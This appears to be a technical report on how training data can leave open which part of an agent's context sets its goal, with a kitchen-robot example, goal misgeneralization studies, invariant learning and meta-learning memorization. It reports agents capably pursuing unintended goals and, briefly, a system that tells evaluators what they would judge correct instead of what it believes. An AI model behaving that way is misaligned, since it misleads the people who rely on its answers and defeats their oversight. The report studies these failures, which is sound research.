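# When training data does not settle which part of the context sets an agent's goal

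## How context can set an agent's goal

Some AI systems pursue one fixed goal, such as winning at chess. Many others can pursue several goals and take the current one from their input, such as a spoken instruction, a photograph of the place to reach, or a system prompt (the standing text that a developer puts ahead of a user's messages to a language model). The designers intend the system to follow a particular rule for getting the goal from the input. Training may produce a different rule that gives the same goal on every training example, in which case the difference appears only once the system is in use.

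Suppose a robot is trained in two kitchens, each with a cup and a plate on the counter. In the white kitchen its trainers always say "fetch the cup", and in the blue kitchen they always say "fetch the plate". After enough practice, the robot brings the right object every time. Then somebody in the blue kitchen says "fetch the cup". Does the robot bring the cup or the plate?

The robot brings the cup if it learned to go by the words, and the plate if it learned to go by the walls. Nobody can tell from the training record which it learned, because both habits produce the same behaviour on every day of training. They lead to different behaviour only in combinations of words and walls that the trainers never tried.

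| Instruction | Kitchen | Seen in training | Going by the words | Going by the walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | white | yes | cup | cup |
| plate | blue | yes | plate | plate |
| cup | blue | no | cup | plate |
| plate | white | no | plate | cup |

Even in this toy case, more than two rules fit the training data. For example, the robot might bring the cup unless it both hears "plate" and sees blue walls.

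The *context* is everything the robot receives that could indicate which goal to pursue. Here, it consists of the sentence and the camera's view of the room, including parts of the view that nobody meant as a signal. The sentence is the *intended cue*, the part of the context that the designer means to set the goal. Wall colour is an *incidental feature*, because it varied with the goal in training but the designer didn't intend it to set the goal. The robot's *binding* is the rule it actually follows after training to get from features of the context to a goal. It could rely on the sentence or on wall colour, for example, and these would be different bindings. *Underdetermination* means that two or more bindings fit all the training data equally well but give different goals on some other inputs.

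In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or have any desire to reach it. In this sense, a robot that reliably brings plates in blue kitchens has the goal of bringing plates there. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour.

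The general difficulty is older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes the best-known version, Goodman's riddle. Goodman defines "grue" as green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The green emeralds examined before that date therefore support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as they support "all emeralds are green".

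### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

The robot could have learned its job in either of two standard ways. In *reinforcement learning*, it acts, its surroundings respond, and a *reward function* scores the result. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. The *value function* $V(s)$ is that expected sum from state $s$ onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the full definitions.

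In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to reproduce an expert's behaviour from examples. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the reward is often unavailable or unused. When the demonstrations have different goals, the policy needs an input that specifies which goal to pursue. *Relay Policy Learning* (2019) accordingly defines goal-conditioned imitation learning as learning a policy $\pi(a \mid s, s_g)$, where $s_g$ is the state to reach.

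The kitchen puzzle is the same whether the trainers rewarded the robot whenever it brought the named object or had a person show it what to do. In both cases, the walls predicted the right object exactly as well as the words did.

### Two ways to write down a goal that varies

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. One such process has one reward function, so a robot with changing errands needs something larger. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied it. Their contextual Markov decision process has a set $C$ of contexts and a function that turns each context $c$ into a decision problem of its own:

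$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c(y \mid x, a), r^c(x), \pi_0^c)$$

All these problems share the states $S$ and the actions $A$, but the transition probabilities $p^c$, the reward $r^c$ and the starting distribution $\pi_0^c$ may change with the context.

Hallak and colleagues were motivated by websites, where visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender or device, and these details are often hidden from the site. Most of their paper is therefore about hidden contexts. Their analysis also assumes that rewards do not depend on the context, so a context that sets the goal fits their definition but falls outside the problem they solve. They call an observable context the simplest case, because the problem then "reduces to correctly generalizing the model from the context". They note that if the number of contexts $K$ is finite, one can learn $K$ separate models.

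The kitchen example shows how demanding the condition "correctly" is. Write the context as $c = (w, k)$, where $w$ is the word and $k$ is the kitchen. The designer intends a reward that depends only on the word, $r^{(w,k)} = r_w$. Training includes only the contexts (cup, white) and (plate, blue). Let $h$ be the function that maps white to cup and blue to plate. Then $r_w = r_{h(k)}$ in both training contexts, so a reward that depends only on the kitchen fits just as well. Learning a separate model for each training context does not solve the problem, because neither model covers (cup, blue).

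Later authors use "context" more broadly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as whatever fixes the particular task or game level for the length of an episode, whether or not the agent can observe it. For a self-driving car, one of the survey's examples, the context includes the goal of the journey, the weather, the time of day and the location. Only the goal should change what counts as a good drive. The rest changes what the car sees and the road conditions, and some of it reaches the car through the same sensors. If every training trip to the airport happened at night, darkness would be an incidental feature, just as blue walls are.

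The other formalism makes the goal a separate input. Earlier work had kept a separate value function for each goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced these with a single network, $V(s, g; \theta)$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. It takes a state $s$ and a goal $g$ and estimates how well an agent starting from $s$ can do at $g$. The corresponding policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, is called a *goal-conditioned policy*. In the simplest version, each goal is a state, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering it. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) connects the two formalisms by describing learning with many goals as the special case of a contextual decision process in which the context influences the reward.

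$V(s, g)$ is attractive because, as Schaul and colleagues point out, such a network can estimate the value of a state and a goal that never occurred together in training. The robot needs this ability for the cup in the blue kitchen. Their own tests were easier than the robot's task, though. In one of them, the training data paired a random half of all possible goals with every state, which would be like the robot hearing each instruction in every kitchen. The robot actually heard each instruction in only one kitchen, so success in that test gives little reason to expect success here.

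### What the network receives

Both formalisms assume that the goal is given. Schaul and colleagues "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from", along with the question of how to represent them. That is reasonable for a paper about value functions, but someone building a robot cannot avoid the issue, because the robot receives pixels and words with nothing to mark which ones specify the goal. Similarly, a language model receives its instructions, examples and their formatting as one sequence of text. The agent has to learn which part of its input sets the goal, and the training data may not contain enough information to settle this.

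A separate slot for $g$ does not solve this. Suppose the state always reveals the goal during training, as the wall colour does. Some policy $\pi'(a \mid s)$ that never uses $g$ then does as well as the best goal-conditioned policy, so training does not favour the policy that uses the slot. The same is true of a more structured design, in which one network processes the state, another processes the goal, and a simple function combines their outputs. The goal network can produce the same output for every goal without reducing accuracy. The slot can also introduce incidental features. For example, a goal image of a cup on the counter also shows the counter and the wall behind it.

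Robotics has a close real counterpart. *Vision-language-action models* are robot policies, built on pretrained vision-language models, that take images and an instruction and produce actions. *LangForce* (2026) reports an experiment in which such a policy learned from images alone, with the instruction masked. Across 24 tasks of the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a version that also received the instruction. Strictly, this shows that the scenes in the data nearly determine the task, so a policy that ignores the instruction can score almost as well as one that uses it. It does not by itself establish that the version with instructions ignores them.

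That requires changing the instruction while leaving the scene alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives robot policies a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. The policies often repeated the behaviour they had learned for that scene, or went for objects they had seen often in training, regardless of the instruction. The problem has persisted. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) cites several studies in which policies carry out familiar tasks even when the instruction is absent or altered.

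Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) give the closest earlier description of a binding in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. They studied a simple environment in which explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others, and proposed that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable. A trained network's binding may therefore be less simple than "go by the walls" and may depend on several features at once.

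Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's weights can both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases, such as a leaning towards simple rules, and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The binding that a given training run ends up with depends on the same factors.

### Three reasons for the wrong result

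A robot told to "fetch the cup" in the blue kitchen may come back without one for different reasons. It may be unable to do the task, because the cups there have an unfamiliar handle and its gripper slips. The reward may have been wrong, because the designer's scoring program used the room's colour instead of the instruction and would have rewarded the robot for bringing a plate. Shah and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* for unintended goals that come from a flawed specification of this kind. Or the reward may have been correct and the gripper may work, but the robot uses the colour of the walls to choose what to fetch. Only this last failure, a wrong binding under a correct reward, is the subject here.

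In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the same trained agent shows a failure of ability in one test and a failure of goal in another. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past the obstacles and followed the bot, collecting negative reward, which is a failure of goal. The reward function was correct throughout, and the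 agent's observations included its past rewards. The agent had learned to take the order from the bot's route, which agreed with the rewards in training.

The agent's competence made the outcome worse, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that an agent that has lost its abilities can cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. They also argue that the preconditions for this are easy to meet. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some other objective must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. They note that almost every real-world problem requires such variety, and that complex environments commonly contain such objectives.

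In the kitchen, a wrong reward and a wrong binding can both lead the robot to fetch a plate. Applying the reward function to the failed episode helps separate them. If the function rewards fetching the plate, the reward is wrong. If it gives no reward, the robot either has the wrong binding or cannot fetch the cup. To check whether it can, a builder could use Shah and colleagues' provisional test, which counts a system as capable of a task if it can learn to perform the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. A few demonstrations of fetching the cup in the blue kitchen would be enough. They would also teach the robot to stop relying on the walls, so a builder who wants to study the original binding should tune a copy.

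Checking the reward can give the wrong answer, because a reward function may never have run on the combinations that training left out and can be wrong there without anyone knowing. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize a related problem, in which an agent with one intended goal learns a *proxy goal* that calls for similar behaviour in most training situations. Their standard example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the same corner, so going to the corner usually looks the same as seeking cheese. (The mouse has one intended goal throughout, whereas the kitchen robot has two, and the open question is which context calls for which.) They assume that the reward is reliable in situations that distinguish the two goals, but acknowledge that in practice it may be misspecified there. Imitation learning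 has no reward function to check, so only the designer's intention determines which object was right.

The three failures also need different repairs. More practice can help a robot whose gripper slips, and correcting the scoring program can help one that was rewarded for the wrong thing. But more practice in the same two kitchens gives a robot that takes its goal from the walls no reason to change, because it already gets full marks in both.

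## Working out which bindings the training data leaves open

A builder can do much of this work with only pen and paper before training anything. The first step is to list the features of the context that varied during data collection, the combinations that occurred, and the goal that was right in each. The next step is to look for rules that give the right goal in every combination on the list. Each rule that fits is a binding that training could produce.

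### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the light in the kitchens also varied, because the trainers always asked for the cup by day and the plate at night. The word, the walls and the light each take two values, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible contexts. A binding assigns one of two goals to each context, so there are $2^8 = 256$ bindings. Training on (cup, white, day) and (plate, blue, night) fixes the goal in two contexts and leaves the other six free, so $2^6 = 64$ bindings fit the data. One of these goes by the word alone, one by the walls alone and one by the light alone.

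The trainers now add two contexts, (cup, blue, day) and (cup, white, night), and the right goal in both is the cup. That leaves $2^4 = 16$ bindings. The wall rule fails in the blue kitchen by day, and the light rule fails in the white kitchen at night, so the word rule is the only single-feature rule left.

| Word | Walls | Light | When trained | By the word | By the walls | By the light | By majority |
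|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | white | day | at the start | cup | cup | cup | cup |
| plate | blue | night | at the start | plate | plate | plate | plate |
| cup | blue | day | added next | cup | plate | cup | cup |
| cup | white | night | added next | cup | cup | plate | cup |
| cup | blue | night | added last | cup | plate | plate | plate |
| plate | white | day | never | plate | cup | cup | cup |
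| plate | white | night | never | plate | cup | plate | plate |
| plate | blue | day | never | plate | plate | cup | plate |

The rule "follow the majority of the three features" also fits all four contexts. So does a rule that ignores the word: bring the plate if the walls are blue and it is night, and otherwise bring the cup. A fifth context, (cup, blue, night), eliminates both rules.

Eight bindings still fit the training data. The trainers have now said "cup" in every combination of walls and light, so all eight bindings set the same goal when the word is "cup". The robot has heard "plate" only in the blue kitchen at night, so the bindings differ on which goal "plate" sets in the other three combinations. One of the eight is "bring the plate only if the word is plate and the walls are blue". Narrowing them to one would require training in all eight combinations of word, walls and light.

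In general, with $N$ possible contexts and $k$ goals, training on $m$ distinct contexts leaves $k^{N-m}$ bindings open. Ten two-valued features already give 1,024 contexts, and twenty give more than a million, so nobody will try them all. It is more realistic to list a few rules that training might plausibly find and, for each pair, look for a disambiguating context, one in which the two rules lead to different behaviour. The word rule and the majority rule differ in just two contexts, (cup, blue, night) and (plate, white, day), where the walls and the light agree with each other but not with the word.

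The count covers only the features listed in the table. If Ana gave every "cup" instruction and Ben gave every "plate" instruction, the speaker's voice predicts the goal in all five contexts, but the table has no column for it. The number of bindings that fit the data is therefore at least the number counted, and usually much larger.

### When two goals look the same

Training data can leave open what the goal is, as well as which feature of the context sets it. Suppose that during training the cup always stands on the left shelf and the plate on the right. When the trainers say "cup", a robot that brings the cup and a robot that brings whatever is on the left shelf do exactly the same thing. This has no established name, so this report uses *goal aliasing* to mean that two or more goals require the same behaviour in every training context.

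The word rule now splits into four bindings, because "cup" may stand for the cup or the left shelf and "plate" for the plate or the right shelf. The wall rule and the light rule split in the same way, so the three single-feature rules become twelve bindings. With four goals and eight contexts, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible bindings in all, of which $2 \times 2 \times 4^6 = 16{,}384$ fit the two original contexts. Training on all eight contexts without ever moving the cup and plate would still leave $2^8 = 256$. To remove this ambiguity, trainers have to swap the cup and plate between shelves for both words, because swapping them only on "cup" errands leaves "plate" ambiguous.

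Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a precise version of this for an intended goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde{R}$. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under goal $R$ in a level $\theta$, where a level is one layout of the environment. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

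A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A policy that is optimal for the intended goal can fail the proxy without making the level C-distinguishing. Suppose the intended goal is "bring something to drink from", the proxy is "bring the cup", and the counter holds a cup and a mug. Bringing the mug satisfies only the intended goal, so the two goals are not equivalent. But a robot that pursues the proxy never loses any reward, so training in this kitchen does not correct it.

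Their first theorem also qualifies the counting above, in which a single mistake eliminated a rule, because real training stops near the optimum rather than exactly at it. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may end at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Let a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels be C-distinguishing, with the rest non-distinguishing. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that passes as trained, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return on the intended goal there. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, swapping the shelves in one episode out of 200 may not rule out the proxy. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

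Sometimes the trainers cannot create the cases that would tell two goals apart. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study an AI that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe directly. In one example, a weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind and must say whether the sun was shining, which nobody has measured. The developers want honest answers, meaning answers that match what the system believes. But a system that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge correct scores just as well, as long as the evaluators make no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof does not rule out methods that look inside the system,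 or methods that make honesty likely without guaranteeing it.

### Linear rules and the number of environments

Real features vary by degree, so bindings can't be counted one by one. The simplest model to use instead is a linear rule. Suppose the robot computes a score $w \cdot x$ from $d$ features, and the score must equal a given value in each training context. Each context gives one equation for the $d$ unknown weights. If $n$ of the contexts are linearly independent, the weights that fit form a set of dimension $d - n$.

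A new context narrows the set of rules that fit only if it is linearly independent of the earlier ones. Suppose we code cup, white and day as $+1$ and plate, blue and night as $-1$, and let the score be $+1$ for the cup and $-1$ for the plate. The two original contexts, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$, are negatives of each other, so they give the same equation, $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$, and a two-dimensional set of rules fits. The contexts $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$ add two more equations, and the only solution is then $w = (1,0,0)$, the word rule.

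These same four contexts left sixteen bindings in the table. Assuming linearity and requiring the score to be exactly 1 removed the other fifteen. But a robot choosing between two objects needs only the sign of the score. If only the sign has to be right, $w = (1,1,1)$, which is the majority rule again, fits as well.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied a broader version of this problem, called *invariant learning*. The data comes in batches called environments, such as the records of different hospitals. Some features relate to the correct label in the same way in every environment, while others, usually called spurious, relate to it in ways that vary between environments. The aim is to find a predictor that uses only the stable features. The label corresponds to the right goal here, and spurious features correspond to incidental ones, though the results in invariant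 learning concern classifiers and regressions, not agents that act over time.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the best-known method, IRM, which looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments this requires. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features follow the same Gaussian distribution, with mean $y\mu_c$, in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features follow a Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary with the environment $e$. The learner observes a mixture of all the features, has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, and knows which environment each example came from.

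If the mixing is linear, IRM's best solution is the correct one exactly when $E > d_e$. Fifty environmental features require fifty-one environments. The reason is the linear count from above. Take a weighted sum of the environmental features with weights $q$. A classifier can put the same coefficient on this sum in every environment if

$$q \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

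This gives $E$ equations in $d_e$ unknowns. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, a solution exists, and the unwanted sum passes IRM's test for invariance. The sum also carries extra information about the label in training, so using it lowers the training loss. IRM's objective therefore ranks the wrong predictor above the right one.

The assumptions of unlimited data and known environment labels favor the learner, but the count applies to only one method. The result is worse when the mixing is non-linear. For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the correct one on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data, yet relies on the environmental features in almost any environment that differs enough from the training ones. No number of training environments is then enough by itself; they have to come close to covering the range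 of environments the system will meet.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments, although its theorem needs a number that grows with the number of parameters in the representation. Two later papers explain part of this gap by using more of the data than IRM does. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps the linear Gaussian model and gives two algorithms. The first compares the average features of each environment and needs $d_e + 1$ environments, like IRM, while the second compares covariances and needs only two, provided that the spurious features have a different variance in each. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) changes the model so that the spurious covariances contain a random component. Its algorithm projects away spurious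 directions in rounds, using a fresh group of environments each time. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$, whereas IRM and ordinary training need a number proportional to $d_e$ in the same model.

So the figure $d_e + 1$ is mostly specific to IRM and its relatives. With two environments of different variance, the data already contained the answer, but IRM's criterion did not use it. But getting by with fewer environments requires assumptions about the shape of the spurious features, which a builder working with camera images can hardly check. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that would need only a constant number of environments in their model, but set it aside as extremely brittle.

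A builder can more easily ask how different the environments are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers environments that differ only in how strongly each spurious feature correlates with the label. If there are $d$ features and the invariant part has dimension $k$, the paper's condition for recovering the invariant part is that the differences between environments span all $d-k$ spurious directions. This takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, though fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If the correlations are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant part. In synthetic tests, raising the measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many samples increased it from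 70% to 100%.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives the smallest worked case, with two features and 200 samples per environment. With two environments, the first feature alone and the two features together both look invariant, and the computed probability peaks at each. A third environment breaks the tie in favour of the first feature alone. A method that reports both peaks is more useful to a builder than one that returns a single answer, because it shows that another environment is needed.

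Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, state the general condition for linear prediction. For any set of features that includes a misleading one, the best linear predictor on that set must differ between at least two environments. They prove that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard with only two environments, even when this condition holds and the solution is unique. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. The training data can therefore rule out every binding but one, and finding that binding can still be impractical.

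In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume almost nothing about how environments are related except that some rule in the class under consideration does reasonably well in all of them. The number of randomly drawn environments a learner needs then depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of environments such that, however the set is divided in two, some rule does well on one part and badly on the other. The result is tight up to logarithmic factors, but its guarantee covers only most new environments from the same source as the training ones. If that source only ever supplies white kitchens with cup errands and blue kitchens with plate errands, a rule that chooses the errand by wall color will also succeed in every new kitchen from that source. The guarantee does not extend to kitchens where that pairing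 breaks.

### How much the instruction adds to the scene

For a robot with cameras, nobody can list all the features of the scene. One can still ask how well the scene as a whole predicts the instruction. Let $\ell$ be the instruction, $v$ what the robot sees and $a$ its action. The conditional entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains after seeing the scene. The conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how closely the action depends on the instruction once the scene is known. By definition it is the drop in uncertainty about the instruction when the action becomes known as well:

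$$H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) = I(\ell; a \mid v)$$

The second term is the uncertainty left over, which cannot be negative. From this *LangForce* derives a ceiling:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Take a scene in which the trainers gave one of two instructions 95% of the time. Its entropy is

$$-0.95 \log_2 0.95 - 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits},$$

against 1 bit if the two instructions were equally common. A policy that ignores the instruction and always does the usual thing is right in 95% of these episodes.

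In the kitchen example, the ceiling is still zero after four training contexts. The word rule is the only single-feature rule left by then, but each combination of walls and light has occurred with only one word, so $H(\ell \mid v) = 0$. This is why "plate if blue and night" could fit without using the word. The fifth context puts a second word into the blue kitchen at night. If all five contexts are equally common, that scene makes up two fifths of the episodes and the word has an entropy of 1 bit there, so $H(\ell \mid v)$ rises to 0.4 bits.

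*LangForce* calls the near-zero case "information collapse" and argues that it prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already supplies. This claim is too strong because the bound describes the training data, where the mutual information is zero even for a robot that follows the instruction. A value of zero therefore does not determine which binding training will produce. When the scene does not determine the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction performs much worse. On a benchmark whose scenes each had several tasks, the same policy design succeeded in 97.4% of trials when trained with instructions and 9.8% when trained without them.

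Before training the robot, a builder can estimate the ceiling by training a separate model to guess the instruction from the first camera frame, before any movement reveals it, and measuring that model's average log loss on held-out episodes. The expected loss of any such model is at least $H(\ell \mid v)$, so a low loss shows that the instruction can be predicted from the scene. A high loss is less informative, since a better model might exist.

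Paraphrases can distort the estimate. If the trainers alternate between "fetch the cup" and "bring me the cup", the entropy of the instruction rises by one bit while the right action stays the same. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid \ell, v)$ and cannot exceed $H(a \mid v)$. Adding wordings does not raise this second bound. Anyone computing the entropy of the instructions should first group them by the goal they ask for.

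### Tasks that a single function can solve

Researchers in *meta-learning* ran into the same difficulty. A meta-learning system trains on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. Those examples are the intended cue for what the current task is. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, noticed that the system often doesn't need them. They call a set of tasks *mutually exclusive* if no single model can solve all of them at once. If the tasks are not mutually exclusive, one function of the input solves every training task, so the system can ignore the examples.

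*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) gives a simple example. In one task the right output is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in another the labels are swapped. A picture of a dog is not enough to determine the right output, so the system has to use the task's examples. If training included only the first labelling, the system could learn to output 0 for every dog and ignore the examples.

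Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples for the task, $x^*$ a new input, $\hat{y}^*$ the system's answer and $\theta$ its learned weights. The answer does not depend on the examples at all once the input is known. Unlike the bound on $I(\ell; a \mid v)$, this is a statement about the trained system, so it describes a binding that training actually produced.

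In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, the system had to estimate how far an object in a picture was rotated from its standard position. The standard position of an unfamiliar object is arbitrary, so the system can learn it only from the examples. There were 50 training objects, few enough for a network to memorize each one's standard position, and 15 test objects. MAML, which adjusts the network's weights to the examples, had a mean squared error of 5.39 on the test objects. A conditional neural process, which feeds the network a summary of the examples, had an error of 8.48. They then added a penalty on the information stored in the weights that do not take part in adapting to the examples. Memorizing the 50 objects requires more of this information than reading the examples does. With the penalty, the error fell to 2.26 for MAML and 2.89 for the conditional neural process. Ordinary weight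 decay reduced the conditional neural process's error only to 6.86.

Their simplest experiment shows that extra input can do harm. Both methods easily learned to fit sine waves of varying height from a few points. When the researchers also supplied a code identifying the height of each training wave, both methods switched to the code and stopped using the points. On new waves with random codes, the conditional neural process had an error of about 0.9 without the penalty and about 0.1 with it. The code played the same role as the wall colour in the robot example.

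None of this was visible in the training error. In the rotation experiment, runs of the same method ended up either memorizing or adapting, depending on the learning rate, the starting weights and the order of the data. The memorizing runs had lower training error, so choosing the run with the lowest error would have selected a system that ignores its examples.

The standard remedy is to create the conflict on purpose. Rajendran and colleagues scramble the labels of each task with a random key $\epsilon$, applied to the examples and the test questions alike. If the input and the scrambled answer together determine both the key and the original answer, the uncertainty about the answer given the input rises by exactly the entropy of the key:

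$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\epsilon)$$

If dogs are always labeled 0 and cats 1, swapping the labels on a coin flip adds one bit of information, which the system can get only from the examples. On Mini-ImageNet, an image benchmark with five classes per task, accuracy on new tasks was 30% when every class kept a fixed label and 43% when the researchers shuffled the labels within the same groups of classes. Also drawing new groups of classes raised accuracy by only three more points.

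When tasks are not mutually exclusive, memorization is possible but not inevitable. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, Rajendran and colleagues reached 98% accuracy on new five-way tasks with fixed labels, as long as they stopped training early. Yin and colleagues got 7.8% with plain MAML on a harder version, with twenty characters per task and one example of each. Rajendran and colleagues attribute their result to the amount of training data, which seems plausible, since many characters are harder to memorize than a few.

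A builder can check for mutual exclusivity by looking for an observation that occurs in training with two different right answers. In the kitchen, the first four contexts contain no such case, but adding (cup, blue, night) creates one. The robot then has to use the word in the blue kitchen at night. With any other combination of walls and light, it may still bring the cup whatever word it hears, and it does so under one of the eight remaining bindings.

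## Forecasting which binding training will select

Bindings that fit the training data equally well get the same training score, so the score can't explain why training selects one over the others. The selection must instead depend on the encoding of the input, the network's architecture, its starting weights, or the way training updates those weights. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how this works.

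### A case with two features

Suppose a linear model receives two numbers that always have the same sign. The first is $1$ or $-1$, the second is $3$ or $-3$, and the target is $1$ or $-1$ with the same sign. The model outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which fits the data perfectly whenever

$$w_1 + 3w_2 = 1.$$

The weights $(1, 0)$ satisfy this using only the first feature, and $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$ satisfy it using only the second.

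Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The second input is always three times the first, so the second weight moves three times as far. Both weights start at zero, so they always have the form $(t, 3t)$. On a positive example the output is $t + 9t = 10t$, which reaches the target at $t = 0.1$, so training ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

Now let the features conflict, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -3$. The output is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the larger feature wins. For features of sizes $a_1$ and $a_2$, the output when the first is positive and the second negative is

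$$\frac{a_1^2 - a_2^2}{a_1^2 + a_2^2}.$$

The sizes are squared because a larger input makes its weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. Dividing the second feature by nine before training removes no information but changes the output in the conflict from $-0.8$ to $+0.8$.

The starting weights also affect where training ends. From $(0.9, -0.3)$, the initial output is zero, as before, and training again adds 0.1 and 0.3. The weights end at $(1, 0)$, which ignores the larger feature. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine the growth rate but not the transmission rate and the duration of infection separately. Fits that start from different guesses about the duration match the early data equally well but can predict peaks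 that differ by orders of magnitude.

For the kitchen's two original contexts, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$, gradient descent from zero gives word, walls and light a weight of one third each. These equal weights produce the majority rule, under which the agent brings the plate when the word is "cup" but the kitchen is blue and it is night. A builder who had considered only the word rule and the wall rule would not have forecast this.

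### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input, from its predictivity, which is the probability that the feature on its own indicates the right label. Size is one factor in availability. In their synthetic data, a "core" feature was right 90% of the time. A "shortcut" feature was right less often, but they made it more available by multiplying its size. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

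When a shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear models showed almost no such bias, unlike in the two-feature case, because here the features sometimes disagreed. Those disagreements showed how much weight each feature deserved, and a linear model could find roughly those weights whatever the features' sizes. When features never disagree, the data doesn't show how to weight them, and even a linear model weights them by size.

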